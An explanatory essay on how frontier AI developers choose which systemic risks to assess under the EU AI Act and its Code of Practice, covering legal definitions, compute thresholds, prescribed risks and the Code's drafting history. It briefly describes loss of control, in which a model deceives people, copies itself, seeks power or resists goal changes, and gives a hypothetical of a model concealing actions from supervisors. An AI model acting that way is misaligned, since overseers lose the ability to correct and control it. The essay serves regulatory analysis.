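# How Frontier AI Developers Choose Which Systemic Risks to Assess, and How Regulators Can Check the Choice

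## What is a systemic risk, and why does the choice of risks come first?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before companies release a new frontier model, they test it for abilities that could lead to very large harms, such as helping an amateur develop a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's computers. They can't test for everything, so they first have to decide which dangers to look for. Risk managers call this decision risk identification. European Union law calls these dangers "systemic risks", which roughly means large-scale risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

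The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of such models (the law calls them "providers") to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Its articles define the term but don't list the risks. In the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the lawmakers wrote that codes of practice should help to establish a taxonomy of them. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published such a code, which independent experts had drafted. Its Safety and Security Chapter (the Code) names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Each developer must also search for other systemic risks itself. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the result.

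### The steps of an assessment

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides a full assessment into four steps. The developer identifies the systemic risks that stem from its model, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from identification. A signatory must complete this process before it places a model on the EU market, and repeat it later under conditions the Code sets.

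CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the laborious work behind each step. For each risk it has identified, the developer writes risk scenarios, which describe how the model could lead to the harm. It then gathers evidence from scientific literature, incident databases and interviews, and tests the model. Some tests are standard question sets. In others, known as red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Uplift studies compare how well people manage a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The developer uses this evidence to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, and compares the estimate with risk tiers. It decides how much risk to accept by setting these tiers itself, but it must set them in advance, so it cannot quietly loosen them just before a launch.

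Developers do all of this work only for the risks they have *identified*. Suppose two developers finish equally capable models, and investment firms plug both into software that trades without human approval. One developer has listed the risk that thousands of copies of its model, reading the same news in the same way, all sell at once and bring down a market. It writes a scenario for this risk, sets a limit beforehand on synchronised selling, and runs a few hundred copies in a simulated market. If the copies exceed the limit, the developer has to add a safeguard or hold back the release.

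The other developer never listed the risk, so it writes no scenario, designs no test and sets no threshold for it. Its model may be just as likely to cause a crash, yet the developer can truthfully report that it analysed every risk it identified and found them all acceptable. The example is invented, but researchers take the mechanism seriously. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) discuss herding among institutions whose models share training data or design, which can amplify market swings.

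Later steps can partly repair an omission. Between full assessments, signatories of the Code run lighter tests at set points, monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents, and they widen the assessment where the findings call for it. But a lighter test still looks for something that somebody thought of, and monitoring and incident reports can reveal a missed risk only once the model is in use. Returning to risk identification does little to help, because a developer does so only after judging its risks unacceptable. If it has listed only a few risks that it finds acceptable, nobody has a reason to lengthen the list within that round.

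### The legal definition

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the Act gives the legal test for which risks belong on the list. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general ...". The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Each of these elements reduces the number of risks that qualify, and some are hard to define precisely.

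The hardest requirement to apply is that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever someone builds a better model. It is unclear what has to be specific to these capabilities. If it is a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, hardly any risk qualifies, because older models also give some help with cyberattacks. If the risk only has to arise from something advanced models can do, nearly every risk qualifies, because that includes things every model can do, such as producing text.

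Hacker and colleagues take a position between these extremes, in which the *level* of risk has to be specific. If an older model might give a would-be poisoner a little help and a frontier model gives a great deal more, the increase makes the risk systemic. They support this reading with the Act's definition of risk, the AI Office's guidelines, and the Act's preamble, which describes systemic risks as growing with capability. Their conclusion that the text does not contain a wider rule is somewhat more credible because they would have preferred one.

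Under this reading, a harm that is grave but about equally likely with old and new models does not count as systemic, so a developer could lawfully leave it off the list. Hacker and colleagues consider this a mistake in the law, and point to image models well short of the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of others. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which an older model can drop out of the definition when stronger models appear, even though its dangers and users have not changed.

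The required impact on the Union market can come from a model's reach, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" damage to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. Because foreseeable damage counts, a developer cannot wait for harm to occur before it lists a risk. Signatories of the Code also recognise that they should look ahead when identifying risks, by extrapolating from how fast people are adopting models and how fast research is moving.

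The word "market" fits awkwardly with fundamental rights. If it is read narrowly, a harm to democratic debate would count only to the extent that it disrupted trade. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, in which rights are part of the legal order that constitutes the market, but they concede that the wording does not settle which reading is correct.

A risk can spread along the value chain, which runs from the developer to the companies that build products on its model, and from them to their customers. A defect in the model can appear in a hiring tool, a bank's chatbot and a hospital's records system in the same week, even though no one at those firms introduced it.

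### The compute presumption

None of these elements has a numerical threshold. The number people usually associate with systemic risk is instead used to decide which models fall under the duties. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of computer arithmetic, such as one multiplication. CSET put GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above this threshold.

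*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how a model's classification can depart from the presumption. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's specific characteristics take it out of the category, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its training data, autonomy and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation. But knowing that its model has crossed 10^25 only establishes for a developer that it must assess systemic risks, not which ones.

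### The duty, and what following the Code is worth

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, gives developers of models in this category four duties. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level and the sources of those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The duty to assess and mitigate covers possible systemic risks in general, and the list of four risks is in the Code, not the Act. A developer that assessed those four and ignored a fifth that met the legal definition would therefore risk breaching Article 55.

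Developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance with the Act until a harmonised standard appears, according to the provision reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. A harmonised standard is a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Compliance with such a standard brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume the developer complies with the Act. Following the Code does not bring this presumption, though commentators, including CSET and Hacker and colleagues, have often written that it does. A developer that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

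The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed any remaining doubt in July 2026. It amended parts of the Act but left the definition of systemic risk, the compute presumption and Article 55 unchanged. In recital 41, the lawmakers wrote that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital cannot create a rule by itself, but this one is consistent with the article it explains.

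The Omnibus also removed a way for the Code to gain more force. Under the older wording of Article 56, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act and give it general validity across the Union, and CSET had expected it to do so. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers can rely on a code that passes.

Signing therefore gives a developer a recognised way to make its case, but it does not shift the burden of proof to the AI Office. A signatory that has left out a serious risk cannot rely on a legal presumption that its list is complete.

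Most of the best-known developers have still signed the Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta has not signed, but Article 55 binds any developer whose model falls in the category, so Meta has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

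The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting wrote, in a statement accompanying the final Safety & Security Chapter, that they had assumed about 5 to 15 developers would face these obligations. They doubted that the compute threshold would keep the number that low. Carey's count for 2025 was around 25 models above 10^25, and the chairs cited estimates of hundreds within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, let developers contest the presumption quickly, consider capability-based thresholds, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

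Their assumption matters for risk identification as well as for cost. It is reasonable to expect a company with a large safety staff to run an open-ended search for unlisted dangers, but that is much more to ask of the hundredth firm that crosses an outdated threshold.

### Is "systemic risk" a measurable category?

Some scholars doubt that the concept is defined well enough for the AI Act to rely on it. In finance, where the term has been used longest, it means the risk that a whole system breaks down rather than one part of it, and economists can study bank runs and the 2008 crash. Carey argues that the Act lacks comparable evidence and uses "systemic risk" as a proxy for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, not as a rigorous or quantifiable category. The Act's definition is recursive because high-impact capabilities are whatever the best models have at the moment. The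 compute threshold does not specify which harms lawmakers meant to prevent. Developers end up deciding which risks count, and Carey expects them to favour those they can quantify and model by technical means.

Carey was writing about drafts of the Code. The final version names four risks, and the charge of emptiness is much weaker for those four. "Not quantifiable" is also too broad. If the legal question is how much more dangerous a frontier model is than its predecessors, an uplift study can estimate that at least roughly for biological weapons. It is much harder to say what the equivalent study would be for a slow erosion of public debate, so Carey's criticism still applies to harms of that kind. A developer and the AI Office could both read Article 3(65) in good faith and still disagree about whether such a harm belonged on the list.

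## What does the EU Code fix, and what does it leave to the developer?

A developer that has signed the Code identifies systemic risks by following the procedure in Commitment 2. Under Measure 2.1 it lists the risks, and under Measure 2.2 it writes scenarios for each one. Every list must include the four risks that the Code prescribes. For any other risk, the Code fixes the order of the steps and the material the developer has to consider, but the developer decides whether to list it.

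### Compiling the candidates

The developer starts by listing risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". Appendix 1.1 of the Code sorts these into risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These five types overlap, and they are so broad that few serious harms fall outside all of them.

The drafters added more specific examples. They include major accidents, concentration of power, and harm to critical infrastructure, public mental health, freedom of expression, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security and democratic processes. They also include illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

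Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they compile their candidates. The Code uses "will" for commitments throughout, so a developer cannot ignore the examples, but it need not include them all. A developer that considered every example and carried over only two could argue that it had complied. The developer's first real choice is therefore which candidates to put on the list.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has written a template that shows how a company might use this freedom. In the August 2025 version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an imaginary developer reviews all five types of risk and mentions five examples: critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, non-human welfare, economic security and concentration of power. The template doesn't mention public mental health, privacy or the environment. METR offers it as an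 illustration, not a recommendation, and a company using it could still consider mental health, though the only prompt to do so would be the general phrase "public health".

The developer must also take certain information into account while it compiles the list:

- general information that is not tied to one model, such as research literature, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and surveys of vulnerable groups;
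- what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but did not;
- relevant information from the AI Office, from the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and from bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The last item gives the AI Office some influence over the list. If the Office sends a developer evidence about an unlisted danger, the developer does not have to agree that the danger is systemic, but it can no longer omit the danger because it was unaware of it.

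Measure 3.1 requires developers to gather general information, though its drafters wrote it mainly for risks that a developer has already identified. The developer must search with the breadth and depth "appropriate for the systemic risk". That standard works well for cyberattacks, which are on the Code's list of risks. But a developer that has not yet recognised a danger has no particular risk by which to judge how thorough its search should be, so it largely decides for itself how widely to look.

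### Deciding which candidates are systemic

The developer then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2 divides the characteristics that describe a risk's nature into essential and contributing ones. The three essential characteristics repeat the legal definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

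The Code lists six contributing characteristics. A risk may grow with the model's capabilities or with the number of people the model reaches. It may materialise faster than anyone can respond, trigger other risks, or be hard to reverse. Or it may allow a few people to cause disproportionate harm. The drafters did not say how many of these characteristics a risk should have or how much weight each one carries. Contributing characteristics also can't replace an essential one. A risk that is not specific to high-impact capabilities does not qualify as systemic, even if the harm spreads quickly, reaches millions of people and is permanent.

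The developer has the most discretion here, because the drafters did not supply the numerical thresholds that the Act's definition lacks. Karathanasis, in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*, criticises the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" in the Act's definition as vague and overlapping, and asks whether developers will exploit the ambiguity. They could, because a developer that wants a short list can remove a candidate risk by reading just one of the three characteristics narrowly.

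Appendix 1.3 is a checklist of 37 sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning, automating AI research and controlling physical systems. Ten are propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as making things up, discriminating or colluding with other AI models. The other thirteen are affordances and further sources, which concern how and where people can use the model, including its tools, its number of users, how closely humans supervise it and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. The Code describes these sources as "potential" and "non-exhaustive", so a developer cannot dismiss a risk just because its cause is not among the 37.

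The checklist is much broader than the essential characteristics, so it can help a developer notice a risk without obliging the developer to keep it among the systemic risks it assesses. For example, the checklist includes discriminatory bias, which less advanced models can also have. Suppose many employers use a frontier model to sort job applications, and it ranks women lower. The developer can easily find two sources of risk on the checklist, the bias and the number of business users. It may still conclude that an older model would have ranked the applicants the same way, and that the harm is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities.

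### The four prescribed risks

The developer must add the four risks prescribed in Appendix 1.4, whatever it concludes about its own candidates. It cannot drop one by arguing that the risk lacks an essential characteristic or that its model is harmless in that respect. If the model is harmless, the developer has to show it in the later analysis.

*Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* risks arise when a model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials. The category covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increase the harm they could do, at any stage from designing the weapons or materials to using them.

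*Loss of control* means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The drafters suggested that this could happen if, for example, a model deceives people, copies itself, seeks power, resists changes to its goals, or autonomously creates or improves AI systems.

*Cyber offence* is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing the code that exploits them, or letting one attacker strike many targets at once. As with weapons, the definition covers both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the damage they can do.

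*Harmful manipulation* is the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The drafters were particularly concerned about long exchanges and about influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

A developer cannot narrow these definitions much. Under the Code's glossary, whatever follows "including", or a variant such as "includes", is the minimum that a term covers. A developer therefore cannot limit cyber offence to attacks that a model carries out alone and ignore the help it gives to human attackers. The developer still has to judge what "significantly", "large-scale" and "sophisticated" mean.

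Most of the examples in Appendix 1.1 fall outside the four prescribed risks. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes that the final text "tries to split the difference" by adding the developer's own search for risks. It also writes that the prescribed list still excludes fundamental rights, which is slightly too strong, because the definition of manipulation mentions fundamental rights and exploitation based on protected characteristics. But a model that ranks job applicants unfairly doesn't manipulate anyone, so the developer will assess that harm only if its own search identifies it.

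### Writing the scenarios

Under Measure 2.2, which is a single sentence, the developer writes risk scenarios for each identified risk, and these must be "appropriate" in type, number and level of detail. The Code sets no minimum number and gives no worked example for developers to compare their own scenarios with. But the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of the assessment, so the AI Office could object if a developer wrote one vague scenario for all biological risk.

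This freedom applies to the prescribed risks too, so a developer can list a risk and still miss the most dangerous version of it. The developer has to base its risk modelling on the scenarios. Its testers must always use state-of-the-art techniques to draw out what the model can do, but the scenarios determine which attacker's skill they have to match. If the only biological scenario involves an untrained amateur, the testers may check whether the model can guide a beginner through laboratory work but not how much it helps an experienced microbiologist, and the Model Report would still cover biological risk.

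The scenarios also affect how much work a developer must do on its next model. If the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had a full assessment, the developer can skip parts of the process, such as external evaluations. In a talk called *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains three models together, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of its effort goes into Opus.

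This exemption applies only if the developer foresees no "materially different" risk scenario for the new model, the model does not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference would materially raise the risk. The developer must still identify the new model's risks before it can make the comparison. But if its original scenarios were few and vague, it will more easily conclude that nothing has changed.

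### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 sets different requirements for the acceptance criteria of prescribed and self-identified risks. For a prescribed risk, the developer must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. In METR's template, for example, a model enters a cyber offence tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, attack challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Testers can check whether a model has reached that limit, even if people disagree about whether eight hours is the right one.

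For a self-identified risk, the developer can use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are not suitable. This exception is sensible because some thresholds would be hard to set, for example how well a model has to write before it endangers democratic debate. A developer forced to invent a number might measure something irrelevant, and would also have a reason to leave any risk it could not measure off the list.

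But the exception also affects the developer's safety framework, which must describe the safeguards the developer would need at each tier and estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. If a developer assesses concentration of power by criteria other than tiers, the AI Office gets neither a forecast nor a tier-by-tier plan of safeguards for that risk, although it gets both for cyberattacks. METR advises developers to include all selected risks in this part of the framework, "not just the four key risks", which would largely close the gap where tiers are feasible.

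A developer that uses criteria other than measurable tiers must describe them, justify how they ensure that the risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for uncertainty. It must also judge whether all the risks taken together are acceptable. CSET observes that developers set their own level of acceptable risk. This is true of the prescribed risks too, so measurable tiers make a developer's standard easier to check but do not ensure that it is strict.

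Apart from the acceptance criteria, adding a self-identified risk creates about as much work as a prescribed one. The developer needs state-of-the-art tests, qualified staff to run them and, unless an exemption applies, independent external evaluators. The drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and test methods. A developer deciding whether to list a doubtful candidate is therefore also deciding whether to take on weeks of extra work.

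### What limits the developer's discretion

The Code's recitals, which introduce the commitments and guide how to read them, restrict the developer somewhat. Signatories accept that where Appendix 1 is in doubt, they should interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. They also accept that all the commitments serve the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and that they should read the Code in accordance with guidance from the AI Office. A developer that picked the narrowest reading of every term because it produced the shortest list would not be acting in good faith. That motive would be hard to prove from outside, but the AI Office can issue guidance that rules a reading out.

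The precautionary recital applies to risks on which scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment, so a lack of good research is a weak ground for leaving a risk out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Anthropic's policy of May 2025 recognised potential risks from highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments as "not yet sufficiently understood". Manipulation is now a prescribed risk, so a signatory can no longer omit it on that ground, and the recital weakens the same argument for risks that are not prescribed. The recital doesn't oblige a developer to list every speculative danger, though. Under another recital, the level of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

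Testing can also reveal risks that the developer didn't expect. Measure 3.2 requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties by exploring the model instead of only running it through fixed questions. A team that explores how a model conducts cyberattacks might notice that it also conceals its actions from its supervisors, and the developer would have to take this into account when it next identifies risks.

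Open-ended testing is still part of analysing risks that the developer has already identified. The team in the example had a reason to examine the model's behaviour during cyberattacks, but perhaps nobody had a reason to examine how it talks to lonely teenagers. So this kind of testing is better at finding unknown versions of listed risks, and closely related risks, than at finding entirely different ones.

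Following the Code brings no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office can still challenge a list of systemic risks that a developer drew up according to the Code. A signatory has to describe its identification process in the Model Report, so the AI Office can examine how it produced the list.

Still, all these limits concern how a developer should search and reason, and none of them adds a fifth risk to the list. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving developers extensive discretion while also involving industry in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight. Whether discretion has this effect depends largely on how developers treat borderline cases.

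### An example: heavy chatbot use and mental health

Suppose a developer is about to release a new frontier model, and some of its staff worry that some people who talk to chatbots for many hours a day will withdraw from friends and family, or that a chatbot will worsen their delusions by agreeing with them. Should the developer include these harms among the systemic risks it assesses?

None of the four prescribed risks clearly covers the risk from a chatbot that is simply too agreeable and that people use too much. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but it involves a *strategic* distortion of behaviour or beliefs that targets large populations or important decision-makers. It might apply if someone deliberately designed the model to make its users dependent. Otherwise the developer has to deal with the risk through its own search.

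The case for including this risk begins with Appendix 1.1, which lists public mental health among the examples that developers will draw upon. To learn more, the developer could survey users, including vulnerable ones, and review incident reports. Appendix 1.3 lists several plausible sources of the risk, such as the model's ability to persuade, its tendency to make things up, the number of people who use it and the vulnerability of their social environment. The risk also has at least one contributing characteristic, since it grows with the model's reach, and the damage to a person's life may be hard to reverse.

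The developer could reason that the risk has the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The new model remembers more of a conversation, sounds more like a friend and adapts better to each user, so people become more dependent on it than on older models. The additional risk is therefore specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Serious harm to public health is a significant impact under the Act's definition, and the harm can spread along the value chain because other companies build companion apps on the model. The developer would then add the risk to its list, write scenarios and, if it cannot find a suitable capability tier, set another criterion, such as a maximum share of heavy users who show signs of dependence in a survey.

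Another developer could start with the same list of candidates, do the same research and leave the risk out. It might accept that many users come to serious harm, but argue that weaker models cause the same harm because people become dependent on a chatbot that is always available and always friendly, and a model does not have to be advanced for that. The risk would then not be specific to high-impact capabilities. Since that characteristic is essential, the developer could exclude the risk regardless of its other characteristics.

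The second developer might add a weaker argument, that the problem lies in the design of chatbot apps and not in the model. The Code applies only to models, but signatories also recognise that they should consider the software into which others will foreseeably integrate a model. A developer that runs its own chatbot can easily foresee that its model will be used in one.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the two developers' disagreement. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 heavy users of an older model develop serious problems because of it, compared with 5 in every 1,000 for the new model. The first developer then has a good argument that the 3 additional cases per 1,000 come from the new model's greater capabilities. If the rate is 2 in 1,000 for both models, the second developer has the better argument.

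But suppose the rate stays the same and the number of heavy users grows from one million to ten million, so that the number of people harmed rises from 2,000 to 20,000. The second developer can argue that this increase comes from the model's reach, which is only a contributing characteristic, and not from its capabilities. The first can reply that nine million more people use the model heavily because it is so capable. The Code does not settle which of them is right.

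The second developer can't leave the risk out without comparing the models, because Measure 2.1 requires it to analyse the risk's characteristics before it decides. If it has no good data for the comparison, the precautionary recital counts in favour of including the risk. The developer might also have to report individual cases of a risk it had decided not to assess, because signatories must report serious harm to a person's mental health to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. They must also consider such incidents the next time they identify risks.

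### Do only risks specific to the frontier count?

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting would probably sympathize more with the second developer. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups behind the Safety and Security Chapter. In their joint statement, the chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier, and called this specificity the "core component" of the legal definition.

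The wording of the Act supports them, and the European Commission repeats it in its questions and answers on the final Code. But their statement is not part of the Code, and the AI Office can interpret the definition differently.

Critics of an earlier draft wanted a much broader reading. In March 2025 they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, and compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argues that once a model is classified as a model with systemic risk, its risks are inherently significant and "do not need further narrowing on severity or significance".

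This argument has a gap, because even if every risk from such a model is significant, a risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. The letter does raise a real difficulty for the chairs, though. The Commission can place a model in the category partly because of how many people use it, and it would be odd to then disregard every harm that comes from the number of users.

The Code itself suggests a position between these two. The drafters treated cyber offence as a systemic risk even though older models could already give attackers some help. They defined both this risk and the risk from weapons partly by whether a model *significantly* lowers barriers or increases the damage. So, at least for these risks, they cannot have meant that a harm must be entirely new at the frontier. They considered how much an advanced model adds, as in the reading that Hacker and colleagues favour.

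Holding self-identified risks to a stricter standard would be inconsistent. A developer that leaves out harm to mental health should therefore have evidence that its new model does not make the harm significantly more likely or more severe. Pointing out that an older chatbot can also cause the harm is not enough, because by that reasoning cyberattacks would not be a systemic risk either.

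## How did four risks become mandatory while the rest were left to developers?

The independent experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final text and divided the risks differently each time. In the drafts of November and December 2024, for example, large-scale discrimination was among the risks that every developer had to assess. The experts moved it to a list of other risks in March 2025 and didn't make it mandatory again in the final text of July 2025.

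As the mandatory list became shorter, the wording on those other risks changed to give developers a stricter duty to look beyond the list.

| Version | Risks every developer had to assess | Examples of other risks | Wording for the other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; **large-scale discrimination** | Major accidents, privacy infringements, surveillance | Signatories "may identify further systemic risks" |
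| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of human oversight; harmful manipulation; **large-scale illegal discrimination** | Infrastructure failures, privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material | Signatories "commit to considering" them in one section, and are "invited to draw from" them in another |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation | **Discrimination**, privacy, democratic processes, the environment | Signatories "shall additionally select" them if they are reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
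| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | **Discrimination**, privacy, public mental health, concentration of power | Signatories must list risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", then assess those they find to be systemic |

### The two drafts of 2024

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a briefing by the think tank CSIS. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) committed signatories to treating six risks as systemic. Four are recognisable in the final Code. The other two were automated AI research, which the drafters thought could speed up AI development unpredictably, and large-scale illegal discrimination.

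Manipulation was a much broader category than it later became. It included disinformation, election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The mandatory list therefore covered much of the concern about democracy.

The draft stated that developers "may" identify risks beyond the six, so a company that assessed only those six would have complied. The drafters knew the list was unfinished, and they published it before settling the test for including a risk. They asked readers what makes a risk systemic, which risks to add next, and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

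Five weeks later, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and colleagues, 2024) supplied a test. The first part was the legal definition, including the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The second part covered the nature of the harm, for example whether it is irreversible or spreads faster than people can respond. The last part was practical and covered whether major international documents recognise the risk, whether a model's developer can assess it meaningfully, and whether anyone has shown how to do so.

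The drafters wrote that they had used these considerations to choose their list of five risks. They merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". They kept discrimination, but now described it as harm from a model's own tendencies, excluding intentional misuse. They worried about automated decisions that affect large numbers of people, and about a biased model passing on its patterns to "many downstream systems".

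The drafters were less clear about the other risks. In one section, signatories committed to considering further risks, but the section on risk identification only invited signatories to do so. In February 2025, before the drafters removed discrimination from the list, MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised the distinction between risks that developers "commit to treating" as systemic and risks that they "commit to considering". The Act's definition mentions fundamental rights alongside public security, so ranking some risks above others seemed at odds with the law. The article also questioned whether a company should judge what endangers fundamental rights or society as a whole.

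The AI Office had a different concern. In a box in the second draft, it pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all developers, including those that don't sign the Code, and suggested that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines. The drafters kept the list in the Code, so a developer that refuses to sign has no prescribed risks to assess and is bound only by the general duty in Article 55.

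### Discrimination leaves the list

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and colleagues, 2025), published on 11 March 2025, listed four mandatory risks and put discrimination in an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". Manipulation was still mandatory, but the drafters removed election interference and democratic values from its description. They described it instead as distorting people's behaviour so that they make harmful decisions, and gave large-scale fraud as an example.

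The drafters explained the shorter list in a brief note, saying they had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but "better addressed" through data protection law, the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the Digital Services Act, or the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms.

Neither reason was new, since specificity was already part of the test in December, when discrimination passed it, and all of those laws already existed. The drafters must have applied the test more strictly or given the other laws more weight, and the note doesn't explain why.

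Specificity is still a respectable reason for leaving discrimination off the mandatory list. Older models discriminate too, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily discriminate more. Keeping discrimination on a list that applies to every frontier model would require showing that advanced capabilities generally make it worse. Employers may plausibly trust a better model with decisions they wouldn't have given to an older one, but this depends on how people use each model, and the drafters could reasonably doubt that it holds for all of them.

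Their appeal to other laws is less convincing, and the best argument against it comes from their own second draft. Suppose a hundred companies build hiring tools on one biased model. If only the rules on AI systems apply, each company has to find and correct the bias in its own tool, although none of them trained the model. The developer might be able to correct much of it once for all of them. The companies know things the developer doesn't, such as the job's requirements and the country's employment law, but that is a reason to give duties to both.

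The drafters also didn't apply this reason consistently. They kept harmful manipulation on the list even though the AI Act already prohibits certain manipulative practices, and they referred to the Commission's guidelines on that prohibition when they defined the risk.

### The appeal to international approaches

Article 56(1) of the AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice. The drafters included this among their principles in each of the first three drafts. In the second, they named four documents they had used to check whether a risk was widely recognised: the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, an interim scientific report on AI safety, a United Nations interim report and an OECD paper.

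This principle helps to explain why weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were on every version of the list, but not why discrimination came off it. In recital 110 of the Act, lawmakers summarised the risks that international approaches had identified, including harmful bias and discrimination "with risks to individuals, communities or societies". The drafters used almost the same words when they put discrimination on their first list.

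On 18 March 2025, a week after the third draft appeared, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, relied on this recital in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*. It objected that the lawmakers had given discrimination and privacy as examples, but the drafters had put neither on the mandatory list. The recital is good evidence that the lawmakers thought discrimination *could* be a systemic risk. That doesn't mean every developer must assess it for every model, because a recital can't override the specificity requirement in Article 3(65).

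By then the drafters had removed the practical questions, including the one about international recognition, from the considerations developers use to select other risks. They explained that these questions "may be subject to change" and might depend on each developer's circumstances.

### The objections of March 2025

The best-known protest was the letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*, reported on 25 March that it came from the lawmakers and the minister who had negotiated the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counted seven members of the European Parliament among the signatories, all rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate a law on behalf of the Parliament and its political groups. The signatories objected to any hierarchy among systemic risks and,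 as Fortune (2025) reported, complained that the drafters had presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary".

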